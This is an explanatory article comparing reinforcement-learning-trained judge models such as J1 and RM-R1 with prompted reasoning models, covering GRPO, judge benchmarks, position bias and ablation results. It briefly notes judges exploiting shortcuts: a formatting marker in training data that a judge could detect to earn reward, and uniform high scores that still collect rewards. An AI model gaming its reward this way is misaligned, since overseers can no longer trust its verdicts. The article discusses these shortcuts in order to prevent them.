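# Judge models trained by reinforcement learning compared with prompted reasoning models

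## What is being compared, and how is a judge scored?

A judge is a language model that assesses another model's output. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, pick the best of several candidate answers, and supply the reward signal when they train a new model. In a team of AI agents, a judge can also review an agent's work and send its findings back to that agent.

Until recently, developers usually got a judge by writing instructions for a general chat model or by training a model to output only a score. In 2025 several groups instead used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason in writing before they judge. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The main examples are J1, from Meta; RM-R1, from a team centred on the University of Illinois; and DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.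 Over the same period, general reasoning models became strong enough that a developer could ask one of them for a review instead of training a judge.

### One function, two reviewers

Suppose an agent has to write a function that takes a list of booked time slots and merges those that overlap or touch. The code is tidy and handles nearly every input, but it merges two slots only if the second starts before the first ends. Bookings for 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 therefore stay separate, even though they touch. A second model reads the specification and the code and has to say whether the function is correct.

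The judge does not run the code. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this execution-free judging and studies it because running every candidate program means managing an environment for each, which scales badly.

A prompted reasoning model is a general model, often a very large one, that is instructed to check code against a specification and give a verdict. It has not been trained for judging. A trained reasoning judge is usually smaller and has practiced on thousands of judgments with known right verdicts. Both write out their reasoning, and either might catch a bug such as a missing "or equal to". The general model has typically had a lot of reinforcement learning too, but that training rewarded solving problems, whereas the judge's training rewarded telling good solutions from bad ones. Much of the dispute is about how far skill at solving problems makes a model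 good at judging solutions.

### Scores, critiques and choices

The older kind of trained judge is the scalar reward model. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe the usual construction: take a language model, replace the layers that predict the next word with one that outputs a single number, and train the result on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. The training fits a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model, in which r_1 and r_2 are the scores of the two answers:

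P(answer 1 is preferred) = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2))

The probability that answer 1 is preferred depends only on the gap between the scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when answer 1 leads by one point. For the time-slot function, such a model might output only the number 2.3. The agent might infer that something is wrong, but it couldn't tell what.

A generative reward model keeps the word-predicting layer and writes a critique, from which a program extracts a score or a choice. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that any instruction-following model becomes one when prompted to judge, so both reviewers in the example belong to this type. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced DeepSeek-GRM, adds a semi-scalar type that produces both a critique and a separate number. The paper also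 points out that a scalar model normally returns the same number every time it is run on the same answer, so repetition gains nothing. A generative model samples its words, so a second run may follow a different line of argument and reach a different verdict. Voting (sampling several judgments and combining them) can therefore help.

Judges also differ in their input. A pairwise judge reads two answers and chooses the better one, while a pointwise judge gives each answer its own score. The agent in the example has submitted one function, so a pairwise judge has nothing to compare it with unless the agent writes another version. A pointwise judge can score the function alone, but its scores may cluster, so that the buggy version and a corrected one both get 8 out of 10. DeepSeek-GRM has features of both, since it gives every answer a score from 1 to 10 but can read several answers together.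 Most benchmarks for judges consist of pairs, which makes it easy to score the judge, but the test differs somewhat from a reviewer's actual job.

### Reasoning models and distillation

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought, often with backtracking and self-checks, before it answers. DeepSeek-AI (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-R1* how to train one using reinforcement learning and rules for checking answers. For a maths problem, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and for a coding problem, a compiler and a set of test cases check the code. A reward that a rule can compute is called a verifiable reward. DeepSeek-AI asked its first such model, R1-Zero, to reason before answering, but deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning.

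DeepSeek-AI then trained smaller models to imitate the reasoning of the large one, a procedure called distillation. Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to judging. They give a stronger model, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a pair of answers and the correct label, ask it to write the reasoning that justifies the label, and train their own model on that reasoning. They argue that distillation alone tends to overfit to patterns in the training examples, so they follow it with reinforcement learning.

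The word "distilled" covers two kinds of training. A small model distilled from R1 has learned to solve problems as R1 does but has not been trained to judge, unlike a model distilled on judging traces.

### How reinforcement learning trains a judge

Judging becomes a task with a verifiable reward once someone has labelled which answer is better. For example, a training pair could be the buggy time-slot function and a corrected version, with the corrected one labelled as better. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a judgment a reward of 1 if it picks the answer labelled as better and 0 if it does not. Chen and colleagues use +1 and −1 instead.

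All three groups turn these rewards into training with Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, PPO, needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well the first should be expected to do. GRPO dispenses with it by comparing several attempts at the same prompt. The current judge writes a group of G judgments of one pair, a rule assigns the rewards r_1 to r_G, and each judgment gets an advantage:

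A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Say the judge writes eight judgments and six of them pick the corrected function. The rewards are six 1s and two 0s, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct judgment gets (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 = −1.73. Training then makes the six correct judgments somewhat more likely and pushes harder against each of the two wrong ones.

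The weights change with difficulty. If only one of the eight judgments had been correct, it would have received +2.65 and the other seven −0.38 each, so a rare success gets a large weight. Using rewards of +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 makes no difference here, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +0.58 and −1.73 either way.

When all eight judgments of a pair are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on large-scale reinforcement learning, shows that as a model improves, it gets more prompts right every time, which leaves fewer useful prompts in each batch. The paper's solution is to sample extra prompts and discard those the model gets all right or all wrong. The useful pairs for training a judge are therefore the ones it sometimes gets right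 and sometimes gets wrong.

The advantage enters an objective that limits how far one update can go. For a single judgment it is roughly

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × KL

Here ρ is the judgment's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. If ε is 0.2, making a correct judgment more likely no longer improves the objective once its probability reaches 1.2 times the original, and making a wrong one less likely no longer does once its probability falls to 0.8 times the original. The KL term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

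When the reward depends only on the outcome, every token of a judgment gets the same advantage. One judgment may pick the corrected function because it adds the missing "or equal to", and another because of its variable names, but both get +0.58 because the reward doesn't measure the quality of the argument. That may not matter much to someone who only wants the verdict, but it matters to a reviewer, who has to give the author the argument too.

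### Where the benchmarks get their answers

A benchmark for judges is a set of answers labeled with the correct verdicts. Seven benchmarks recur in this literature, and the standard for a correct verdict varies among them.

CodeJudgeBench is closest to the time-slot example. It has 5,352 pairs based on competitive programming problems, and in each pair the judge must pick the correct program, the correct repair of a broken program, or the correct unit test. Jiang and colleagues labelled the pairs by running unit tests on the programs and comparing the generated tests with reference outputs. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assembled 350 pairs from hard questions with checkable answers in knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. They sampled several answers per question from GPT-4o, kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer with a wrong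 one. Because the same model wrote both answers, their style offers little evidence of which is right. Only 42 of the pairs are about code.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which has two parts that are best considered separately. PPE Correctness contains model answers to five established tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, labelled by each test's own checker. PPE Preference contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Each vote records which answer a user preferred, which may not be the correct one.

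RewardBench contains 2,985 prompts in chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer that people have verified. Its reasoning section includes pairs of correct and buggy code in six programming languages. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) focuses on small errors and misleading style. One of its wrong answers differs from the right one by a single word, saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum "entanglement" instead of "superposition". Every answer in RM-Bench comes in a short, a detailed and a detailed-and-formatted version, so the judge sometimes has to prefer a plain correct answer to a more detailed or formatted wrong one. Unit tests and known solutions determine the code and maths labels, and human annotators checked the responses.

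*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) offers four answers per prompt with one correct, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. Ties, one of the six domains, is an exception and has several correct answers. Most of the 1,865 prompts are previously unused questions from real users. The labels come from programs that check whether an answer obeyed a precise instruction, from two language models that must agree on whether it is factually accurate, and, for maths, from a majority vote whose results people then verify.

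Of these collections, *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) relies most on another model's judgments. It contains over 18,000 pairs from 49 real-world scenarios, plus lists in which the judge must place one winner above every loser, and its labels come from GPT-4's scores. On a sample, human annotators agreed with those labels about 75% of the time for helpfulness and 78% for harmlessness, so a judge that disagrees with a label isn't necessarily wrong.

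### Why the order of the answers matters

A well-known weakness of pairwise judges is that the verdict can change when the two answers swap places. Suppose a judge sees each of ten pairs twice, once with the correct answer first and once with it second.

| How the judge does on a pair | Pairs | Right with correct answer first | Right with correct answer second | Right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
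| Right in both orders | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Right only when the correct answer comes first | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right only when the correct answer comes second | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong in both orders | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6** | **5** |

This judge's accuracy, averaged over the two orders, is 70%. Its position-consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it gets right in both orders, is 50%. This stricter measure can never exceed the lower of the two single-order scores, and it gives low scores to judges that ignore the content of the answers. A judge that always picks the first answer has an average accuracy of 50% and a position-consistent accuracy of zero, while one that picks at random gets 50% and 25%.

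Published scores differ in which of these measures they use. Tan and colleagues judge every JudgeBench pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as wrong, though a correct verdict in one order and a tie in the other still counts as correct. Whitehouse and colleagues follow the both-orders rule for JudgeBench but use a single random order for PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench. Jiang and colleagues run both orders on CodeJudgeBench and average the results. So a score of 60% would be far above guessing on JudgeBench but only modestly above it on CodeJudgeBench. Pointwise judges that read one answer at a time cannot change their verdict when the order changes, but they can give both answers the same score, which does not identify the better one.

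### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

"Trained judges beat prompted models" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

A developer choosing a judge will usually want to compare a small trained judge with a large prompted model, because the small one is likely to be cheaper to run. But the two also differ in size, base model and general reasoning ability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of judge training. If the large model wins, its size may be the whole explanation, and judge training may still have helped the small one a lot.

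Measuring the effect of judge training requires comparing the same base model with and without it, but there is more than one possible baseline. The larger J1 judge starts from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model that does not reason at length by default. DeepSeek has distilled R1's general reasoning into that same base model. Comparing J1 with the plain Llama measures the combined effect of learning to reason and learning to judge. Comparing it with the distilled version comes closer to isolating the effect of learning to judge, although the two also differ in training method and data. Whitehouse and colleagues list both baselines in one table with the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters to J1's 70 billion, and readers can reach quite different conclusions depending on which rows they compare.

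The remaining comparison is between more training and more test-time compute, meaning computation spent while judging, through longer reasoning or more samples. Training costs a sum T once, while taking k votes on each piece of work instead of one, at a cost of c per judgment, adds (k − 1) × c every time. If a single judgment from the trained model also cost c and were as accurate as k votes from the untrained one, training would pay for itself after T / ((k − 1) × c) pieces of work. Whether the two are ever equally accurate has to be tested, and a developer can also train a judge and then take several votes from it. Tables of results can therefore mislead, because they may list a trained judge with 32 votes next to a prompted model that answered once. The difference can be credited to training only if both models are given the same number of samples.

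## How can a judge be trained on questions that have no checkable answer?

The training described above needs a label for every pair of answers, and for many requests no program can supply one. Unit tests can show whether the time-slot function works, but no comparable test exists for improving a cover letter or explaining a safety rule. A developer could pay people to compare answers, but that is slow and costly. J1's developers at Meta instead take an ordinary answer and have a language model write a deliberately worse one, so they know the right verdict in advance.

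### Writing a worse answer on purpose

J1's training set contains 22,000 such pairs. In 5,000 of them, the prompt is a maths problem and the worse answer is a wrong solution. The other 17,000 start from chat prompts. A language model receives the user's request with an ordinary answer, and writes a closely related request that differs in meaning. It then writes a high-quality answer to the new request. This answer is used as the worse one in the pair because it doesn't address what the user asked, even though it may be fluent, well organized and correct for the new request.

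One of the published pairs is based on a puzzle about whether three objects can be lined up as described. In the original, the table must stand to the right of the bag and to the left of the box, and the bag must stand to the right of the box. This is impossible, because the first two conditions put the bag to the left of the box. In the modified puzzle, the table must stand to the right of both other objects, and the bag to the left of the box, which is possible in the order bag, box, table. A good answer to the modified puzzle therefore concludes "possible", which is wrong for the original, and the label favours the answer that concluded "impossible".

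The same method could produce the bug in the time-slot function. If the modified request asked for a function that merges slots only when they overlap, a correct answer to that request would leave 9 to 10 and 10 to 11 separate.

J1's training pairs need no human votes, and Whitehouse and colleagues list only 22,000 of them, compared with 237,000 for DeepSeek-GRM. The labels assume that the ordinary answer is decent and that the modified request differs enough from the original that an answer to it fails to satisfy the original. A smaller change to the request produces a more realistic flaw but makes it more likely that the "worse" answer is acceptable.

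### From a label to a reward

A pairwise J1 judge receives a correctness reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 otherwise. During training, it writes five judgments for each prompt, and GRPO compares their rewards. If the judge correctly picks "impossible" as the better answer to the puzzle in three of the five, those three get an advantage of +0.82 and the other two get −1.22.

A judge trained with GRPO learns nothing from a pair it gets right every time, so blatant mismatches are of little use. A judge that is right about a pair 95% of the time will get all five judgments right in 77% of cases.

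The correctness reward alone doesn't stop a judge from favouring whichever answer comes first. Meta's researchers therefore put both orders of each pair into the same training batch and add a consistency reward, which the judge earns only by picking the better answer in both orders. They tested the two changes separately with a judge built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All figures in the table are percentages.

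| 8B judge | PPE Correctness: accuracy in each order | PPE Correctness: right in both orders | PPE Correctness: verdict changes with order | JudgeBench: right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 54.7 / 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 | 32.3 |
| Trained on one random order per pair | 58.3 / 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 36.6 |
| Trained on both orders | 59.2 / 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 | 42.0 |
| Both orders plus consistency reward | 58.4 / 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 | 45.4 |

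The consistency reward raises position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness from 39.1% to 43.9%, but accuracy in a single order falls slightly, so the judge has become more consistent without getting better at identifying the right answer. The share of pairs it gets wrong in both orders, calculated by subtraction, rises from about 24% to 27%, so some verdicts that used to change with the order are now wrong in both. The 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench is about 12 of its 350 pairs, too few to be strong evidence of improvement.

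### Scoring one answer at a time

A pointwise judge sees only one answer at a time, so it can't favour whichever answer comes first. But it has to output a score, and J1's labels record only which of two answers is better, so the correct score for the "impossible" answer is unknown and could be 7 or 9.

J1 rewards the judge only when its scores rank the two answers in the same order as the label. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 in a separate pass, and a program compares the scores. For example, if the "impossible" answer gets 8 and the "possible" answer gets 6, the scores agree with the label and the judge gets the reward. Whitehouse and colleagues call this distant supervision because the label doesn't specify either score.

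The 8B pointwise judge reaches 53.8% position-consistent accuracy on PPE Correctness, ten points above the best pairwise judge in the table. This lead overstates its skill because a pointwise judge that assigns random scores and never ties would get 50%, whereas a pairwise judge that guesses at random gets both orders right only 25% of the time. Measured in a single order, the best pairwise judge is ahead, at about 58%.

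Pointwise judging compares better with pairwise judging at 32 billion parameters. J1's pairwise judge of that size averages 74.4% accuracy across the two answer orders and is right in both orders 65.2% of the time. The pointwise judge is right 69.3% of the time and ties on another 13.0%. Breaking those ties at random would raise its accuracy to about 75.8%, so ties account for its entire shortfall against the pairwise judge's 74.4% average.

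For the version of J1 published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Whitehouse and colleagues trained judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters. The most important addition to the method is a multitask judge, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which learns pairwise and pointwise scoring together from the same labels. They found that it was more accurate at each task than a judge trained on that task alone. In pairwise scoring, it averages 76.5% accuracy over the two orders of the responses and is right in both orders on 67.0% of pairs. In pointwise scoring, it gets 70.6% right, with 10.5% ties. But its pairwise verdicts change with the order on 17.0% of pairs, against 14.5% for the judge trained on pairwise scoring alone.

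A reviewer with only one piece of work to judge would have to use the pointwise mode, and the training gives pointwise scores no fixed meaning. A judge that scored everything between 9 and 10 could earn every reward as long as it ranked the answers correctly. The 32B multitask judge gives mostly high scores, between 8 and 10, and the gaps between good and bad answers are smaller in pointwise use than in pairwise use. A score of 8 for the time-slot function is evidence that it is better than a function that scored 6, but not that it is correct. A team that wanted a pass mark would have to find one by testing the judge on work of known quality.

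### When a consistency bonus cancels out

Adding a bonus for consistency to the reward does not always affect training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained judges of creative writing, another field without checkable answers. Their labels came indirectly from people. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to predict which of two stories got more votes on Reddit, then used it to label the pairs on which smaller judges trained. The smaller reasoning judges received 1 point for a correct verdict, plus a bonus point if the majority of sampled judgments was right with the stories in both orders. GRPO's normalisation removes this bonus, so it had no effect on training.

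The algebra is short. Within one group of judgments, all written for the same pair in the same order, the majority condition either holds or fails for everybody. Every correct judgment in the group therefore earns the same reward c, which is 1 without the bonus and 2 with it. Let a_i be 1 if judgment i is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so that its reward is c × a_i. Multiplying every reward by c also multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by c:

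A_i = (c·a_i − c·mean(a)) / (c·std(a)) = (a_i − mean(a)) / std(a)

The c cancels out of the advantages. If four of five judgments are right, rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 give the correct ones an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −2.0. Rewards of 2, 2, 2, 2, 0 give the same advantages, apart from a negligible difference caused by the tiny constant the software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Raychev and colleagues therefore don't attribute their results to the bonus. With what was effectively the plain correctness reward, their 4-billion-parameter judge still improved from 60.0% to 83.2% agreement with the labels.

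Does J1's consistency reward cancel too? That depends on whether it distinguishes between correct judgments in the same group. Suppose the training program matches each judgment with one judgment of the same pair in the other order, and pays out only when both are right:

| Matched judgments | First order | Second order | Reward for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | 1 |
| 2 | right | right | 1 |
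| 3 | right | right | 1 |
| 4 | right | wrong | 0 |
| 5 | wrong | wrong | 0 |

The correct judgments in the first order no longer all earn the same reward, so nothing cancels. The fourth judgment even gets a negative advantage, −1.22, for a correct verdict, because its partner was wrong. Over many samples, though, the effect is sensible. If the judge is right 90% of the time in one order and 30% in the other, a correct verdict earns the reward 90% of the time in the weak order but only 30% of the time in the strong one. Training therefore pushes three times as hard towards correct verdicts in the weak order. Normalisation doesn't change that ratio, because both groups have the same rewards and so the same standard deviation.

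The cancellation therefore comes from the group-wide majority vote and doesn't affect every reward for consistency. J1's results also suggest that its consistency reward didn't cancel. If it had, the last two rows of the table of 8B judges would describe the same training method run twice, and the fall in order-dependent verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% would be due to chance.

Another of J1's ablations (experiments that change one ingredient at a time) helps estimate how much scores vary by chance. Giving wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0 should make no difference after normalisation, unless malformed outputs get some third value. But when Meta's researchers tried it, the 8B judge's average over five benchmarks fell from 61.8 to 60.4, while its PPE score barely changed (59.8 and 59.6). A gap of a point or so in the average may therefore be noise. Adding a reward for following the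 output format gave an average of 61.0, within that range. It is safe to conclude that neither addition helps overall, but not that either does harm.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, Zheng, Yuan and colleagues address the same weakness by building each group from several orderings of one question, so that GRPO's comparison includes consistency across orderings.

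### What else matters in the recipe

Most of the other choices that Meta's researchers tested made little difference. The 8B judge scored 59.8 on PPE when it output a verdict, 60.2 when it output two scores and 59.5 when it output both. Prompting the judge to plan its evaluation and then carry out the plan gave an average of 62.1, against 61.8 for the default prompt. But a bonus for more varied output, intended to encourage exploration, made the judge's texts longer and more repetitive and lowered its scores on all five benchmarks.

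A more informative experiment trained a scalar reward model from the same 8B base model on the same synthetic pairs. The scalar model averaged 66.6 over the five benchmarks, while J1 averaged 69.2 and was ahead on four of them. The pairs alone can't explain J1's lead, since both models were trained on them. They do seem to explain a good part of J1's ability, because the scalar model isn't far behind.

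### What the judge learns to write

In one published trace of J1's reasoning, the judge compares two solutions to the problem of adding up the sums of all two-element subsets of the numbers 1 to 6. It first works out the answer itself. Each number appears in five of the 15 subsets, and the numbers add up to 21, so the total is 105. It then confirms that the first solution also reaches 105 and finds the step where the second adds its partial sums incorrectly. In other traces, the judge lists criteria for a good answer or revises its first assessment.

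Two of these habits come partly from J1's default prompt, which instructs the judge to include its evaluation criteria and, when helpful, a reference answer. Reinforcement learning may well have made the judge better at using criteria and reference answers, but the judge didn't have to discover them in training. The prompt has no instruction to go back and re-check, so that habit is better evidence of something the model could already do or learned in training.

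The reasoning is also fairly short. Most pairwise judges settle at around 500 tokens (word fragments, so somewhat fewer words), and the pointwise judge settles at 300 to 400 because it has no comparison to write. That is enough to check a sum, but it may not be enough to trace a long program through its edge cases.

A judge's reasoning is harder to assess when the question has no checkable answer. In a comparison of two answers about protective equipment for electrical work, J1's reasoning favors the more concise one because the other adds unrequested material about training colleagues. This is a reasonable opinion, but another grader might have welcomed the extra material, and no calculation can settle which answer is better.

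### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

One concern about J1's data is that good models seldom answer the wrong question. They make smaller mistakes, such as an error in the seventh step of a derivation or "less than" where they needed "less than or equal to". In the puzzle about the three objects, the worse answer begins by restating the conditions and gives one of them as "the box is to the left of the table", the reverse of what the user wrote. A judge could reject the answer by comparing that line with the request, without solving the puzzle. Checking an answer against the request is useful, but it won't find a flaw in code written by someone who understood the request.

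J1 also improves at judging real errors. PPE Correctness consists of models' genuine attempts to answer questions, and Whitehouse and colleagues report the scores by subject. The 70B pairwise judge gains 12.9 points over its base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on maths, 6.9 on general knowledge, 6.4 on code, 5.0 on instruction following and 4.7 on graduate-level science. The gain on code is encouraging because the training set has no dedicated coding pairs. But the largest gain is in maths, the only subject where the training pairs contained actual wrong solutions. Instruction following improved much less, although practice with distorted requests might be expected to help most there. The pattern fits the view that realistic errors make better training material, but the subjects also differ in how much a judge can gain by reasoning for longer.

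Members of the same team have since replaced J1's planted flaws with answers that a small model wrote itself. *RLLM* (Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues), which also appears in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026), trains a judge whose scores are meant to serve as the reward for training that small model, Qwen3-1.7B. The small model wrote 16 answers to each of a set of maths problems, and a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, marked each answer correct or incorrect. The judge was trained on a balanced set of 18,774 of these answers. Its reward also changed. The judge scores one answer and earns 1 if its score matches the larger model's mark, so here a pointwise score does have a fixed meaning.

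They trained two more judges from the same Qwen3-32B base in the same way, one on answers from a weaker Llama model and one on answers from the stronger Qwen3-8B. All three judges became more accurate on new answers from the model whose answers they had trained on. But only the judge trained on Qwen3-1.7B's answers improved that model's maths more than the untrained judge did. Skill at catching one model's errors apparently carries over poorly to another model, even when the judge has trained on real errors from a stronger model. The evidence is indirect, because it measures how much Qwen3-1.7B improved, not how many of its errors each judge caught. Still, it casts doubt on training a general-purpose judge on planted flaws, and it suggests that a reviewer for a team of agents should be trained on those agents' own work.

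Training on realistic errors doesn't help a judge that is too weak to recognize them. On held-out answers from Qwen3-1.7B, training raised the 32B judge's accuracy from 70.3% to 81.1%. A judge built on Qwen3-1.7B, which had to find the kind of mistakes it makes itself, improved only from 56.6% to 56.9%.

RLLM's solution brings back the original difficulty, because marking real answers requires a trustworthy grader. For the maths problems, a much larger model could fill that role. For open-ended chat, Whitehouse and colleagues used a prompted judge with no judge training and left training on the author's own answers to future work. Votes, as in the creative-writing experiments, are one alternative, but the model trained on them agreed with held-out votes only 79% of the time, and votes reflect taste as well as quality. Planting flaws is the only one of these methods that can label a pair of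 answers to an open-ended request without a person or model comparing them.

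## Does it help to make the judge write criteria or solve the problem first?

J1 prompts the judge to include criteria and, when helpful, a reference answer, but lets it decide how to use them. RM-R1's prompt sets a fixed procedure for using both. Chen and colleagues reasoned that criteria suit open-ended requests, which can be answered well in many ways, whereas answers to maths and programming problems mostly need to be correct.

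The judge therefore starts by classifying the task as "Reasoning" or "Chat". Reasoning covers maths, code and other tasks that need domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers conversation, rewriting, safety questions and general requests for help. For a reasoning task, the judge writes its own solution and then compares the two answers with it. For a chat task, it writes a rubric (a set of criteria), weights each criterion and justifies its choices. It then goes through the criteria one by one, quoting or paraphrasing the answers. The weights affect the verdict only through the judge's own reasoning, because no program adds them up. The time-slot function would count as reasoning, so the judge would write its own merging function before assessing the one submitted.

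### Symptoms of sickle-cell disease

Chen and colleagues compare the verdicts of two 14-billion-parameter judges on one example. The judges are RM-R1 and a version trained by reinforcement learning without the distillation stage. In the example, a user types "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Chatbot A gives a bare list of 11 symptoms. Chatbot B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and suggests seeing a healthcare provider. Both judges classify the task as chat and write a rubric.

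The version without distillation weights relevance at 40%, and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each. It picks A because A's list is long and tidy. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It picks B, the labelled answer, on the grounds that "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss" in A's list are not typical of the disease.

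Accuracy is a better leading criterion than relevance for a medical question. But RM-R1 is probably wrong about vision loss, since sickle-cell disease can damage the retina. A's list also includes jaundice and swollen hands and feet, well-known signs that B leaves out. So the judge chose a sensible criterion but applied it with incomplete medical knowledge, and it would still have earned the full reward.

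### Two stages of training

RM-R1's training begins with distillation on about 8,700 pairs, roughly 12% of the data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged these pairs first and got about a quarter of them wrong, mostly the harder chat pairs. Chen and colleagues then gave o3 the faulty reasoning and the right verdict, and asked for a corrected version. Around 2,000 of the examples therefore contain reasoning that o3 wrote to reach a verdict it had been given.

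The remaining pairs, about 64,000, are used for reinforcement learning with GRPO. The judge writes seven judgments of each pair, and each earns +1 or −1 for its verdict. Unlike J1's data, these pairs include plenty of code. In 8,000 of them, one answer is a working program and the other is the same program with a planted bug. Another 10,000 are maths pairs, and the rest come from a public collection called Skywork. Chen and colleagues removed about 30% of that collection because the rejected answers from one source always contained a formatting marker that the accepted answers never did. A judge could have earned its reward on those pairs by looking for the marker.

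The RM-R1 paper gives a formal argument for adding reinforcement learning after distillation. It argues that distillation does less to train a judge out of shortcuts. Suppose a judge could get most verdicts right by preferring the longer answer. If this shortcut fails on 1% of the distillation examples but on 10% of pairs in general, giving it up improves the imitation by one point and the reinforcement learning reward by ten. The argument assumes that the shortcut fails on few pairs in the distillation set. It has less force for RM-R1 itself, because the developers had o3 repair the wrong judgments instead of discarding them, which kept the hard pairs in the set.

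When Chen and colleagues trained a 14B judge by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation first, its judgments grew steadily longer, but its reward dropped sharply near the end of training, which they suspect was due to overfitting. With distillation first, the reward rose smoothly. This is one comparison at one size, and the 32B judges trained without distillation still scored well.

### What each ingredient adds

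The main ablation starts from Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct and adds the ingredients one at a time. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

| 32B judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, prompted | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, plain prompt | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| + rubrics for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
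| + task classification | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| + distillation first (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt accounts for 3.7 points of the 5.6-point rise in the average. Each later addition raised it by only 0.6 or 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient.

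In the separate section scores, rubrics gained about a point on hard chat and on safety and did nothing for reasoning, as one would expect. The paper's best evidence for solving the problem first is that the reasoning score rose from 94.2 to 96.3 with task classification, which includes the instruction to do so. Distillation added three points on ordinary chat and lost one on reasoning. Ordinary chat has only 358 prompts but counts for a quarter of the average, so nearly all of distillation's apparent benefit comes from about 11 prompts. That gain also mostly restored what the model had lost in reinforcement learning, since the untrained model scored 95.8 on ordinary chat.

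However, RewardBench alone is a poor basis for evaluating distillation. A second experiment uses three benchmarks to compare judges that learned to reason against judges that learned to output only the verdict.

| Training of the 32B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, distillation pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Distilled reasoning, same pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
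| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| Distilled reasoning, then verdicts only | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 | 77.8 |
| Distilled reasoning, then reinforcement learning (RM-R1) | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

When trained on all the data, RM-R1 scores 81.2 overall, compared with 77.4 for the verdict-only judge. The two are only half a point apart on RewardBench, and most of the gap comes from RMB. Distillation on under 9,000 pairs had already produced most of the RMB gain, but training the distilled judge further on verdicts alone erased it, lowering the RMB score from 72.0 to 65.4. RMB's labels come from GPT-4's scores, so some of the improvement may be closer agreement with how large commercial models judge.

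The experiment gives good evidence that judges do better when they reason than when they give only a verdict. It doesn't separate the effect of writing criteria or solving the problem first from the effect of reasoning in general, because no judge in it was trained to reason freely.

### Starting from a model that already reasons

Chen and colleagues also trained judges from Qwen models into which DeepSeek had distilled R1's general reasoning. These judges skip the first stage and go straight to reinforcement learning on all the data. Their prompt asks for an impartial comparison and a verdict, without mentioning rubrics or solutions.

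| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 32B, from a chat model, full procedure | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |
| RM-R1 32B, from a reasoning model, plain prompt | 90.9 | 83.9 | 69.8 | 81.5 |
| INF-ORM 70B, scalar reward model | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.7 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 77.7 |

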